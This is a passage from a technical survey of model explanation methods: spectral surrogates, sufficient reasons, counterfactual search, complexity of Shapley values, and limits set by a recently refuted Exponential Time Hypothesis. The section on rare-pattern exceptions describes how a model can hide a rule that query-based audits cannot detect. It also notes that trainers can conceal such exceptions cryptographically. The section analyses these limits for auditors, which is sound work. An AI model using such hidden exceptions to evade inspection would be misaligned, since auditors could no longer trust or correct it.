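The features in a masking function can also be training examples, as in data attribution, where masking an example means training the model without it. Butler and colleagues used the results of 300,000 existing training runs, each on a random half of the 50,000 small training images in CIFAR-10. For a given test image, they looked for training images that matter more together than separately (synergy) and for images that duplicate one another (redundancy). The redundant pairs they show are visibly similar to the test image. The evidence is mostly visual, and they acknowledge that their definition of synergy sometimes picks out redundant images.

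They also treated the attention heads of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, which combine information from different positions in a text, as features. For three groups of 96 heads, they switched off random subsets 5,000 times and measured accuracy on 120 history questions. They then used ProxySPEX to choose which heads to keep. The pruned models scored higher on the remaining 111 questions than models pruned with LASSO or the best of 5,000 random choices, though with 111 questions a score near 60% has a standard error of almost five percentage points. Interactions within a layer made up a larger share of the weight in late layers than in early ones.

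### What a faithfulness score establishes

Nearly all the headline results rest on faithfulness, and the test masks come from the same distribution as the masks used to measure it during fitting. About half of the words are missing from a typical test mask. For a text of 100 words, only about one random mask in 25,000 keeps 70 words or more. A surrogate can therefore score well even if it describes the model's behaviour on fragments and not on anything close to the original text. (The choice of what replaces a masked word matters too, as "When features are not independent" explains.)

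Kang and colleagues respond to this concern with a second test that starts from the complete input. They use each surrogate to choose a few features whose removal should change the output most, then remove them and run the model. For inputs of 32 to 63 features, SPEX did better than all the other methods on DROP and HotpotQA, and on film reviews it did about as well as methods that list all pairs. In a similar test, removing the features ProxySPEX chose changed the output over 20% more than removing those LASSO chose. The human labels in HotpotQA are another check that doesn't depend on random masks, although the model may not use the sentences that people need to answer a question.

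These methods start by assuming sparsity. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that SPEX can fail on a function that isn't sparse, but fresh masks would reveal the failure as low faithfulness. A faithfulness score of 0.71 on the longest reviews means that the surrogate's error equals 29% of the output's variance. We can't tell from the score whether the missing part consists of many tiny coefficients or of interactions too large to decode. SPEX's decoder is designed for sets of up to five features, so its results can't establish that larger interactions are rare. Interactions of five or more features were substantial in the neural networks that Fumagalli and colleagues tested.

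Even a high faithfulness score leaves individual interactions uncertain. If the outputs are scaled to have a variance of 1, a faithfulness of 0.9 means, by Parseval's identity, that the squared errors of all the coefficients add up to 0.1. The surrogate could then contain ten coefficients of 0.1 whose true values are all zero. Someone who wants to rely on one interaction can estimate its coefficient separately, which takes a few thousand runs of the model.

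Another objection is that a surrogate describes what a model computes but not how. One program can compute the exclusive-or of two bits by comparing them and another by looking up the answer in a table, yet both have the same spectrum. Butler and colleagues agree that these are different questions, and they present the search for important combinations of inputs as a first step before studying the internal mechanism that uses them. Their experiment with attention heads partly addresses how the model computes, but switching off a head is also a form of masking and may put the model into states that never occur in normal use.

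Direct intervention offers stronger evidence about a particular explanation. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model answered incorrectly 92% of the time. Shapley values attributed the errors to the two occurrences of "trolley", while SPEX found a harmful interaction among those two words, "pulling" and "lever". *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports that replacing "trolley" with a synonym made little difference, but replacing all four words reduced the failure rate to nearly zero. The synonyms kept the text fluent, so this result doesn't depend on how the model responds to missing words. However, the test used a single prompt, and the paper doesn't report the effect of replacing four other words with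 synonyms.

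## Sufficient reasons: explaining one decision with a guarantee

Influences, attributions and surrogates describe averages over many inputs. An applicant the lender has refused may want to know which of her answers determined that one decision and what change would reverse it.

A sufficient reason, or certificate, is a set of features whose values guarantee the decision whatever the other answers are. The full form is always a sufficient reason, so only short ones are informative. A sufficient reason is minimal if removing any feature would break the guarantee. Another reason may still have fewer features, and the smallest reason has the fewest of all. A counterfactual is an input that gets the opposite decision, preferably one that differs from the applicant's in as few features as possible.

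The table applies these definitions to three applicants under the loan rule.

| Income, guarantor, house | Decision | Minimal sufficient reasons | Minimal changes that reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes, yes, yes | approve | {1, 2}, {1, 3} | {1}, {2, 3} |
| no, no, no | refuse | {1}, {2, 3} | {1, 2}, {1, 3} |
| yes, no, no | refuse | {2, 3} | {2}, {3} |

The influences are 3/4, 1/4 and 1/4 in every row because they are computed for the whole rule, not for each applicant. They don't show that the all-yes applicant's income needs a second feature to guarantee approval, or that the all-no applicant's lack of income is enough to guarantee refusal. They are misleading for the applicant with only an income, because income has the largest influence but appears in no sufficient reason for her refusal.

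The last two columns determine each other. A change can't reverse the decision if it leaves all the features in some sufficient reason untouched, so every reversing change includes at least one feature from every reason. Conversely, if a set includes at least one feature from every reason, the features outside it are not sufficient, so some change within the set reverses the decision.

*On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (2020) points out that the minimal reasons behind an unbiased decision sometimes prove that the classifier is biased. Suppose that having a guarantor were a protected feature. Changing it alone would not change the decision for the all-no applicant, so that decision is unbiased. But the feature belongs to her minimal reason {2, 3}, and without it the other feature no longer guarantees the decision. There must therefore be two applicants who differ only in having a guarantor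 and get different decisions.

### Reasons that hold for most completions

An exact reason must hold for every completion, meaning every setting of the features outside the set, however unlikely. A probabilistic reason with error ε only has to preserve the decision for a share 1 - ε of completions. The spectrum gives this share directly. With the features in S fixed at the applicant's values, every parity that includes another feature averages to zero, so

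average of g over the completions = Σ ĝ(T) x_T, summed over the subsets T of S.

For the all-yes applicant and S = {1}, the sum is 1/4 - 3/4 = -1/2. The rule therefore approves 3/4 of the completions, and income alone is a reason with error 1/4. A set is an exact reason when the sum is -1 or +1.

Adding a feature can make a probabilistic reason worse. For the applicant with an income and a guarantor but no house, fixing her income preserves the approval for 3/4 of completions, but fixing both her income and her lack of a house preserves it for only half. An exact reason remains exact when features are added, which makes exact reasons easier to search for.

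Probabilistic reasons can be much shorter than exact ones. *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* (2023) compares the two on networks with two-valued weights that distinguish pairs of handwritten digits. For 0 against 8, exact reasons averaged 28.8 features, and probabilistic reasons with error at most 0.01 averaged 10.1. Across six pairs of digits, the probabilistic reasons had 35% to 65% as many features as the exact ones but took about 60 to 700 times as long to compute.

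### Following one path of a tree

A decision tree supplies a reason for each of its decisions, namely the features it reads on the way to a leaf. An investigator could fit a tree to a model and read off the reasons, but a tree that imitates a complex model may have too many leaves to build. Blanc, Lange and Tan (2021), in *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations*, avoid this by constructing only the path that one input follows:

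1. Estimate a score for every feature, and add the feature with the highest score to the reason.
2. Fix that feature at the applicant's value, and repeat on the function that remains until the reason has k features.
3. Run the model on random completions to estimate the reason's error, and report failure if it exceeds ε.

The score is a form of influence. It measures how much fixing the feature lowers the noise sensitivity, averaged over the feature's two values. If the noise redraws each feature with probability p, the spectral formula for noise sensitivity gives

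score of i = (p/2) Σ (1 - p)^(|S|-1) ĝ(S)², summed over the sets S that contain i.

This is the formula for influence, but with less weight on larger sets. In the loan rule, feature 1 has the highest score. If the search stops once the decision is settled, the all-no applicant gets the reason {1}, and the all-yes applicant gets {1, 2} or {1, 3}. The applicant with only an income gets all three features, one more than she needs, because the search starts with income.

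The popular method Anchors, by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, instead adds the feature that most reduces the reason's error. Blanc and colleagues show how this can fail when the rule is the parity of two of the n features. Fixing any single feature leaves the error at 1/2, so the error gives no basis for choosing the first feature, and the search may add all n - 2 irrelevant ones. By the formula for completions, the error depends only on coefficients of subsets of the features already chosen. Influence also counts the larger sets, so it identifies both relevant features immediately. A version of Anchors keeps several candidates at each step, but it fails on similar examples, and *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) notes that it too has no approximation guarantee. In tests on decision trees, *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) found that Anchors often included features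 that were not on the input's path.

#### The guarantee for typical inputs

Let C be the average size of the smallest exact reason over all inputs. For the loan rule, C is 1.5. Blanc and colleagues prove that for at least a fraction 1 - δ of uniformly random inputs, their algorithm returns a reason that has error at most ε and size polynomial in C, 1/ε and 1/δ. The size doesn't depend on n, but the number of queries and the running time also depend polynomially on n. Each feature on the path takes time proportional to n²k².

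The proof relies on a theorem by Smyth, which implies that a function with short reasons on average is close to a shallow decision tree. An earlier result shows that a tree built greedily from the scores is then also close to the function. If the greedy tree is wrong on few inputs overall, most of its paths have few wrong completions, so most paths give good reasons.

The polynomials are far too large to predict anything about a real model. Smyth's theorem gives a depth proportional to C²/(εδ)^9, which is about 4 × 10^18 for C = 2 and ε = δ = 0.1, ignoring the constant factor. An investigator can instead use the algorithm's last step, because about a thousand random completions are enough to check any proposed reason.

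The restriction to typical inputs can again exclude the people who matter most. For an "and" of twenty features, C is barely above 1 because one failed condition is enough to explain a refusal. But explaining the decision for the only approved applicant takes all twenty features. If the algorithm follows a path of ten features for her, only 1 in 1,024 of the possible completions is approved, so it reports failure.

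### Where monotone models escape

Exact reasons are harder to verify because a set S has 2^(n-|S|) completions and a single exception disqualifies it. One run of the model is enough if the rule is monotone, meaning that changing a "no" to a "yes" never turns an approval into a refusal. To check whether a set of "yes" answers is a reason for an approval, the investigator switches every other feature to "no" and runs the model. If the model still approves, it approves every completion. For a refusal, the investigator keeps a set of "no" answers and switches everything else to "yes".

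A method due to Angluin uses this check to shorten an approved applicant's list of "yes" answers, dropping each one that the approval doesn't need. It takes at most about n queries and ends with a minimal reason. Let k be the smallest number such that every input has a reason with at most k features. In a monotone rule, every minimal reason has at most k features, so the one this method finds does too.

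Other rules lack this property. Suppose three answers on a form select one of eight others, and the lender approves if the selected answer is "yes". Every decision has a reason of four features, the three selectors and the selected answer. But for an applicant who answers "yes" to all eight, those eight answers are also a minimal reason, because if any one were left out, it could be "no" and be the one selected. The gap between the sizes of these two reasons grows exponentially with the number of selectors.

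*An Optimal Algorithm for Certifying Monotone Functions* (Gupta and Manoj, 2022) speeds up the search when the rule is monotone. The algorithm lists the approved applicant's "yes" answers in order and uses binary search to find the shortest initial stretch that secures approval when every other answer is "no". The last feature in that stretch must belong to the reason, so the algorithm keeps it and repeats the search among the features before it. For the all-yes loan applicant, the shortest stretch is {1, 2}, so the algorithm keeps feature 2, and the next search adds feature 1. With k = 5 and a thousand features, this takes at most about 55 runs, compared with about 1,000 for Angluin's method.

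Their result closed a gap left by *The Query Complexity of Certification* (Blanc, Koch and colleagues, 2022), whose algorithm needs about k^8 log n queries. That algorithm repeatedly fixes the most influential feature, with influence measured at the odds of "yes" for which the rule approves half of all inputs. The O'Donnell-Saks-Schramm-Servedio inequality guarantees that each step makes progress. For k = 5 the factor k^8 is 390,625, so Angluin's method is better for most forms. The table gives the bounds up to constant factors.

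| Access and type of rule | Enough | Necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Queries, monotone rule | k log n | k log n |
| Queries that change one feature at a time, monotone rule | n | n |
| Queries, any rule | 2^k · k log n | 2^k + k log n |
| Random examples, monotone rule | 2^k · k log n | 2^k + k log n |

The k log n term in the lower bounds comes from counting the bits needed to identify the reason among C(n, k) possible sets, the same argument that gives the logarithm in low-degree learning. The 2^k term for general rules comes from a rule that approves only applicants with k particular answers, since a query matches an unknown combination with probability only 2^-k. Both monotonicity and queries are therefore necessary to keep the number of evaluations polynomial in k.

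These bounds are for finding a reason of size k, but an applicant's smallest reason may be shorter. Gupta and Manoj prove that finding the smallest reason can take half of C(n, k) queries even in a monotone rule, where k is now the size of that smallest reason. Their example approves anyone with more than k "yes" answers, plus anyone with one secret combination of exactly k. For k = 5 and a hundred features, finding the combination can take about 38 million queries. An investigator who misses it can still give a reason only one answer longer, because any six "yes" answers are also sufficient.

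*Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations* (2022) proves that deciding whether a feature belongs to at least one minimal reason is NP-hard even for monotone classifiers.

#### Balanced influence for other rules

If the model isn't monotone, an investigator with its full description can still use a solver for NP problems, such as a program that searches for solutions to logical formulas. *Certification with an NP oracle* (Blanc, Koch and colleagues, 2022) uses such a solver to find exact reasons whose size is at most proportional to k^5, for any input. Its algorithm again fixes influential features one at a time, but ordinary influence isn't enough, because sampling can estimate it without a solver, and an algorithm based on it alone would therefore solve NP-hard problems efficiently.

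They replace ordinary influence with balanced influence, the probability that flipping a feature changes the decision when half of the inputs are random approvals and half are random refusals. For an "and" of nine features, each feature's ordinary influence is 1/256, but its balanced influence is slightly above 1/2, because flipping any feature of the one approved input leads to a refusal. They need the solver to draw inputs that receive the rarer decision and to confirm the final reason.

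### Finding the nearest counterfactual

The obvious way to search for a counterfactual is to try changing each feature alone, then every pair, and so on. For the loan applicant who answered no to all hundred questions on a form, this can take 5,051 runs of the model. Each additional feature that the nearest counterfactual changes multiplies the number of runs by a factor that grows with n.

In *A query-optimal algorithm for finding counterfactuals*, Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2022) again follow paths in a tree without building all of it. For monotone rules, they can follow paths in a tree that computes the model exactly. If changing one feature reverses the decision, that feature must appear on the applicant's path, because otherwise the changed input would reach the same leaf. If no single change reverses the decision, the algorithm changes each feature on the path in turn and examines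 the new paths.

In the loan rule's natural tree, the all-no applicant's path tests only feature 1. Changing that feature to "yes" still leads to a refusal, but the new path also tests features 2 and 3. Changing either of those as well leads to an approval, so the search finds both nearest counterfactuals, {1, 2} and {1, 3}, without trying the other 97 features.

Let s be the largest sensitivity of any input, and let Δ be the number of changes in the nearest counterfactual. The algorithm takes s^(O(Δ)) · log n queries and returns all the nearest counterfactuals with high probability. Any algorithm needs at least s^(Ω(Δ)) + Ω(log n) queries in the worst case, so only the constants in the exponents can improve. A search that changes one feature at a time needs about n queries even when s and Δ are both 1. Returning all the nearest counterfactuals is useful because the applicant can't make some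 changes. Blanc and colleagues give the example of someone who can work towards a higher income but can't change a history of defaults.

For general classifiers, *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) proves that finding even one counterfactual is NP-hard, because a model may approve only the inputs that satisfy a difficult logical formula. But one call to a solver is enough, so the problem is manageable whenever the solver can solve the formula.

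### The cost of the smallest reason

Finding the smallest reason is hard because there are many candidate sets, and each has many completions. In *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019) studied the probabilistic version for circuits, which compute yes/no functions and are a special case of neural networks. They showed that for any required share of completions from 1/2 up to but not including 1, deciding whether a reason of at most k features exists is NP^PP-complete. The "NP" reflects the search over sets, and the "PP" reflects counting completions exactly.

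Sampling can replace the counting if the investigator accepts an uncertain answer for sets whose share is just below the threshold. A modest number of random completions is then enough to decide the other sets. The search over sets remains hard, however. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always come within a factor n^(1-α) of the smallest size, for any α > 0. In the worst case, an efficient algorithm may therefore return nearly the whole form when a few features would be enough. The 2021 path-following algorithm is consistent with this result because it may fail on some inputs, and its reasons are measured against the average size for the model rather than the smallest size for each applicant.

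How hard it is to find the smallest reason also depends on how masked features are treated. For networks with ReLU units, *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* (2025) proves that the problem is NP-complete if masked features take fixed baseline values, since one run of the network can then check a candidate set. If the reason must hold for every value of the masked features within a given range, the problem is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, the class of questions of the form "is there a set such that every way of filling in the rest gives the same decision?" Computer scientists believe that Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems would remain hard even with an instant solver for NP problems.

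### Which models are tractable

How much computation an explanation takes depends on both the model and the question. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) compares single decision trees and linear models (points systems) with ensembles that combine the votes of many such models.

| Task | One decision tree | One linear model | Ensemble of either |
|---|---|---|---|
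| Check a proposed reason | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Find the smallest reversing change | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Find the smallest reason | NP-complete | polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Count the completions that keep the decision | polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

A points system is easy because its features don't interact. The investigator ranks them by how many points the applicant would lose if each took its worst value, and fixes the largest until the rest can't overturn the decision. Sampling again makes the entries for counting less serious than they look. (Exact Shapley values are also hard for these ensembles; see "Rare rules and exponential costs".)

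How hard a small ensemble is to analyze depends on the kind of models it contains. With a few decision trees, an investigator can check every combination of leaves. Three trees with 64 leaves each have at most 262,144 combinations. Two linear models are enough to make the problem hard, because together they can require an applicant's points to equal an exact total. Deciding whether any completion reaches that total is the subset-sum problem, which is hard only when the points are numbers with many digits. If a lender awards small whole numbers of points, an investigator can still tabulate the possible totals.

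#### Low-order interactions are not enough

Neural additive models extend points systems by giving each feature its own small network and adding the outputs. A program called a verifier can prove bounds on each network's output, though verification is NP-hard in general. Finding the smallest sufficient reason for these models takes only a linear number of verifier calls, and *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) shows how to run them in a logarithmic number of parallel rounds.

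Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) prove in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* that this doesn't extend to models with small interactions, which low-degree spectra seem to describe. If each network may take a fixed number of features, finding the smallest reason becomes Σ₂ᵖ-hard, as it is for general networks. Here the score has low degree, but the decision depends on whether the score passes a threshold. A yes/no decision that itself had low degree would depend on few features, so its reasons would be easy to find.

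Refaeli and colleagues show that the problem becomes tractable in two cases. In the first, the interactions are sparse and overlap little. In the second, sufficiency is replaced with a stricter condition, which allows the masked features to take different values in different networks. Suppose two networks share a masked feature and output -2 and 3 for one of its values, and 3 and -2 for the other. The true total is always 1, so the decision does not change. The stricter condition also considers -2 - 2 = -4, and so rejects the reason. Any reason that meets the stricter condition is still sufficient, but it may be larger than necessary. Even so, across nine benchmarks, their methods produced significantly smaller reasons than standard algorithms, which remove features one at a time and whose results depend on the order of removal.

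#### Reasons for the average applicant

Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, found a sharp difference between explaining one decision and explaining a policy. A global probabilistic reason is a set of features that preserves the decision for a required share of completions on average over all applicants. For uniform yes/no features, the spectrum again gives the share:

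average share preserved = 1/2 + 1/2 Σ ĝ(T)², summed over the subsets T of S.

Adding a feature can only add squares to this sum, so the global share never falls, whereas the share for one applicant can. An investigator can therefore start with all the features and remove them one at a time until removing any other would make the share too low. The remaining set is guaranteed to be minimal. Bassan and colleagues prove that this takes polynomial time for decision trees with independent features. They prove the same for any model that runs in polynomial time, provided the applicants come from a fixed dataset. Finding a minimal probabilistic reason for one applicant is NP-hard even for a decision tree.

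The global reason doesn't replace the local one. In the loan rule, income alone preserves about 81% of decisions on average (1/2 + 1/2 · 10/16), but for the applicant who has an income and nothing else, it preserves the refusal in only 25% of completions.

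## Rare rules and exponential costs

The amount of computation grows exponentially for several of the tasks described so far, but for different reasons. Structure in the spectrum can make it unnecessary to run the model on every input. It doesn't help with rules that apply to very few inputs, which an investigator may find only by examining the model's weights or training data. Some explanations are hard to compute exactly even with a complete description of the model. No amount of computation on a network's outputs can show how the network produces them.

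### Running the model on every input

The most direct way to get a spectrum is to run the model on all 2^n inputs and average. The averaging takes little compute with the fast Walsh-Hadamard transform, which goes through the features one at a time and pairs the inputs that differ only in that feature. It replaces each pair's values, a for "no" and b for "yes", with (a + b)/2 and (a - b)/2. This is the same formula used to get coefficients from a decision tree, applied to a tree that tests every feature on every path. For the loan rule, the transform takes three rounds, one per feature.

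| Income, guarantor, house | Output | After feature 1 | After feature 2 | After feature 3 | Coefficient of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no, no, no | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | constant |
| no, no, yes | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | x₃ |
| no, yes, no | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | x₂ |
| no, yes, yes | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | x₂x₃ |
| yes, no, no | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 3/4 | x₁ |
| yes, no, yes | -1 | 1 | 1 | -1/4 | x₁x₃ |
| yes, yes, no | -1 | 1 | -1/2 | -1/4 | x₁x₂ |
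| yes, yes, yes | -1 | 1 | 0 | -1/4 | x₁x₂x₃ |

For n features, the transform takes n · 2^n additions and subtractions. With thirty features that is 32 billion, which takes about half a minute at a billion per second. Running the model on every input takes far longer. At a millisecond per run, twenty features take about a million runs (17 minutes), thirty take about a billion (12 days), and a hundred take about 10^30 (4 × 10^19 years).

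Computing the exact spectrum of an arbitrary function takes all 2^n runs, because every coefficient depends on every output. Far fewer runs can be enough if the function is known to have structure. For example, a function of degree 3 is determined by its outputs on the forms with at most three "yes" answers, since these give all of its Möbius coefficients. A form with a hundred questions has 166,751 such versions. If the spectrum is sparse, the search methods described earlier can need even fewer runs. But these savings depend on the model having the assumed structure, and a model can depart from it on a few inputs without visibly affecting the estimates.

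### A rule that applies to one pattern

Suppose a model follows an ordinary rule h, except on inputs that match one particular pattern of k answers, where it may do something else. Call the model with the exception g. A uniformly random input matches the pattern with probability 2^(-k). The two functions differ by at most 2 on those inputs and by nothing elsewhere, so

|ĝ(S) - ĥ(S)| = |average of (g - h) · x_S| ≤ 2 · 2^(-k)

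for every set S. The same bound holds for influences. Flipping feature i can have a different effect in g and h only if the input matches the pattern before or after the flip. Each of these has probability 2^(-k), so

|Inf_i(g) - Inf_i(h)| ≤ 2 · 2^(-k).

The rule "approve if all nine features hold" attains both bounds. Each feature has an influence of 1/256, compared with 0 under "refuse everyone", and each coefficient differs by 1/256 between the two rules.

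For a pattern of thirty features, the bound is about 2 × 10^-9. Estimating one coefficient that precisely from random inputs would take about 3 × 10^18 samples, far more than it takes to find a matching input by chance. Adding up the small changes doesn't help, because Parseval's identity limits the sum of their squares to 4 · 2^(-k).

The investigator must therefore run the model on an input that matches the pattern. Even if she knows which k features are involved, there are 2^k possible combinations of values, and each query tests only one of them. Choosing queries in light of earlier outputs makes no difference, because until a query matches, every output is what the ordinary rule would have given. After q queries, the chance of having found a randomly chosen pattern is at most q/2^k. This limit applies to every method that only runs the model, including the bucket search, SPEX and stability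 certificates.

Not knowing which features are involved adds less to the cost than one might expect, because each form tests one combination for every set of k features at once. There are C(n, k) · 2^k possible patterns, and a random form misses any given one with probability 1 - 2^(-k). About

N = 2^k · (ln C(n, k) + k ln 2 + ln(1/δ))

random forms therefore include a match for every pattern with probability at least 1 - δ. The table applies this to a form with a hundred questions and 99% confidence.

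| Features in the pattern | Largest change in a coefficient or influence | Chance that a million random forms match it | Random forms that cover all such patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 × 10^-3 | nearly 100% | 43,000 |
| 20 | 2 × 10^-6 | 61% | 69 million |
| 30 | 2 × 10^-9 | 0.09% | 90 billion |

An auditor of a fast model can thus rule out exceptions that depend on ten answers, but not those that depend on thirty. She also has to recognise an exception, for example by comparing each output with a surrogate's prediction. Once she has found one matching form, she can easily find the pattern by changing each answer in turn, which takes a hundred runs. This may miss features that the ordinary rule also uses.

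A pattern that is rare among random forms can be common among real ones. Suppose thirty questions ask about unusual events, such as a bankruptcy or a fraud conviction, and 99% of applicants answer "no" to each, independently. About 74% of applicants then answer "no" to all thirty. A special rule for these applicants would determine the outcome of most real applications and be obvious in an archive of past decisions, but it would not show up in a spectrum estimated from uniformly random forms.

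#### What weights and training data add

The limit of 2^k queries doesn't apply to an investigator who can look inside the model. If the exception is a branch of a decision tree, she can read it off the tree. In a network with one hidden layer, a single unit might detect the pattern by adding up thirty answers with weights of +1 or -1 and turning on only when the total reaches its maximum. She can then read the pattern from the signs of the thirty weights.

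In a deeper network, many units may contribute to detecting the pattern, and it need not correspond to any single set of weights. The investigator can still use a solver to search for an input on which the network's output differs from the surrogate's, but this problem is NP-hard in general.

Training data can help if the model learned the exception from examples. Suppose the training set contains a hundred approved applications that the ordinary rule would refuse, and all share the same thirty answers. Any other answer would agree across all hundred by chance with probability 2^(-99), so comparing the files isolates the pattern. The investigator can then test it on the model with a few queries. However, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a trainer can hide some exceptions so well that no efficient inspection finds them, even with full access to the model.

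### Why exact Shapley values are hard to compute

Complete access doesn't make every explanation easy to compute. The Shapley values used here replace masked features with independent random draws. Their sum is the difference between the model's output for the applicant and its average output, so anyone who has the values can work out the average:

average of g = g(x) - (sum of the Shapley values of g at x).

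For the all-yes loan applicant, the values are -11/12, -1/6 and -1/6. They sum to -5/4 and the output is -1, so the average output must be 1/4, which means the rule refuses five of the eight possible applicants.

Exact Shapley values therefore reveal how many inputs a model approves. For a general logical formula, finding this number is #P-hard, meaning that it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are easy to check. Rare rules are part of the difficulty. A circuit that approves one input out of 2^100 has a slightly different average output from one that approves none, and exact Shapley values must reflect that difference. A program that computed them quickly for every circuit could decide whether a given circuit approves any input, which is an NP-complete problem.

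Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020), in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, proved that the reverse also holds. If the features are independent, a program that can compute the model's average output for any odds of "yes" and "no" can also compute the Shapley values in polynomial time. This follows from the arrival times introduced earlier. Suppose each feature other than i keeps the applicant's value with probability t and is redrawn otherwise. The average effect of fixing feature i is then a polynomial in t of degree at most n - 1, so its values at n different points determine it. Its integral from 0 to 1 is the Shapley value of feature i. Each point requires two averages. Van den Broeck and colleagues reach the same result by solving a system of linear equations.

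Whether exact values are feasible thus depends on how easily one can average the model.

| Model | Exact Shapley values, independent features |
|---|---|
| Linear regression | polynomial |
| Decision tree | polynomial |
| Sum or average of decision trees | polynomial |
| Logistic regression | #P-hard |
| Neural network with sigmoid units | #P-hard |
| General "and of ors" or "or of ands" | #P-hard |

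A decision tree's average output is easy to compute because each input reaches exactly one leaf, so the average is the sum of each leaf's output times the probability of reaching it. For the loan rule's natural tree, this gives 1/2 - 1/4 - 1/8 + 1/8 = 1/4. If an ensemble sums its trees' outputs, its average is the sum of the trees' averages. If it takes a majority vote instead, the averages can't be added this way, and *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) proves that exact Shapley values become intractable to compute.

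*The Tractability of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations over Deterministic and Decomposable Boolean Circuits* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2020) gave a direct polynomial-time algorithm for a wider class of circuits that includes decision trees. In these circuits, the inputs to an "or" gate are never true together, so their probabilities add. The inputs to an "and" gate depend on different features, so their probabilities multiply. The loan rule takes this form if we write it as "feature 1, and either feature 2 or feature 3 without feature 2". Its approval rate is 1/2 · (1/2 + 1/4) = 3/8.

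A longer paper by the same group, *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations* (2021), shows that dropping either condition makes the problem as hard as it is for circuits in general. Replacing "a and b" with "not (not a or not b)" removes every "and" gate from a circuit. The condition on "and" gates then holds automatically, so it can't make the problem easier by itself.

The result for logistic regression is more surprising, since the model is only a points system followed by an S-shaped curve that turns the total into a probability. Van den Broeck and colleagues prove hardness by a reduction from number partitioning, a close relative of subset sum. As with the pairs of linear models in the previous section, the difficulty disappears when the points are small whole numbers, because a program can tabulate the possible totals and their probabilities. Explaining the total before the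 curve is applied is easier still, because the total is a linear function.

*On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* shows that exact Shapley values for neural networks are hard to compute even when masked inputs are replaced with fixed baseline values. According to *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (2025), the problem becomes tractable for networks with two-valued weights and activations if both width and sparsity are limited, but limiting depth alone isn't enough.

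#### Dependent features and approximate values

These polynomial-time results assume independent features. With conditional removal, computing Shapley values can be hard even for a model that returns one of its inputs. Van den Broeck and colleagues prove this for naive Bayes distributions, in which all features depend on one common cause, and for distributions given by the rows of a dataset. Averaging a model over a thousand recorded applicants takes only a thousand runs, but the Shapley value also requires the average for each of the 2^n sets of kept features, over the rows that match the applicant on that set. TreeSHAP therefore can't compute exact conditional values in polynomial time unless every problem in #P can be solved in polynomial time.

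The hardness results concern exact values, so sampling avoids them if the features are independent and a small error is acceptable. For each sample, the investigator puts the features in a random order, keeps the applicant's values for those before feature i, redraws the later ones, and runs the model with and without the applicant's value for i. For any model, about 4,240 of these pairs of runs are enough to estimate feature i's contribution to the approval score to within 0.05 with 99% confidence. That error is small enough for most purposes, but too large to detect the effect of a rare exception on most applicants.

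### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Proofs that a computation is hard usually rest on an unproved assumption. Researchers refuted one of the most widely used, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), in October 2026. ETH, which Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed in 1999, concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any setting of n yes/no variables satisfies a list of conditions, each an "or" of at most three variables or their negations. It says that 3-SAT takes at least 2^(εn) steps for some fixed ε > 0. This is stronger than P ≠ NP, which most computer scientists believe and which would mean only that no polynomial-time algorithm solves 3-SAT.

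OpenAI and Anthropic each published a proof that ETH is false. According to Anthropic's *A 2^(o(n)) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core of its algorithm without human input, and the company has formalised the result in Lean. Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reports that Mazor and Pass followed in November with a self-contained proof of 18 pages. The algorithms also count the satisfying settings, in time

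2^(O(n · log log n / √(log n))).

These results will not speed up any auditor's computation. The exponent grows only slightly more slowly than n. For a million variables, the factor that multiplies n is still 0.97, using base-2 logarithms and ignoring the hidden constant. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the faster of OpenAI's two algorithms is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, improved Anthropic's algorithm and still found that it overtakes the best existing methods only at about 2^420 clauses, in the favourable case of one clause per variable. The observable universe has roughly 2^266 atoms. Majdoddin also proved that for general formulas, no algorithm of the same kind can gain anything below about 2^6000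 variables.

They do change which lower bounds have a proof behind them.

| Limit | Assumption | Effect of the refutation |
|---|---|---|
| About 2^k queries to find an unknown pattern | none | none |
| Statistical queries needed to learn a junta | none | none |
| Hardness of smallest sufficient reasons and exact Shapley values | P ≠ NP | none |
| ETH-based lower bounds for learning decision trees | ETH | proofs no longer support them |
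| Hardness of learning noisy parities | no fast algorithm exists | none known |

Query bounds still hold because they depend on how much information an investigator can collect, regardless of computing power. NP-hardness results still hold because the new algorithms take more than polynomial time. Cook's post on the original proofs, *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (2026), notes that the status of P versus NP is unchanged.

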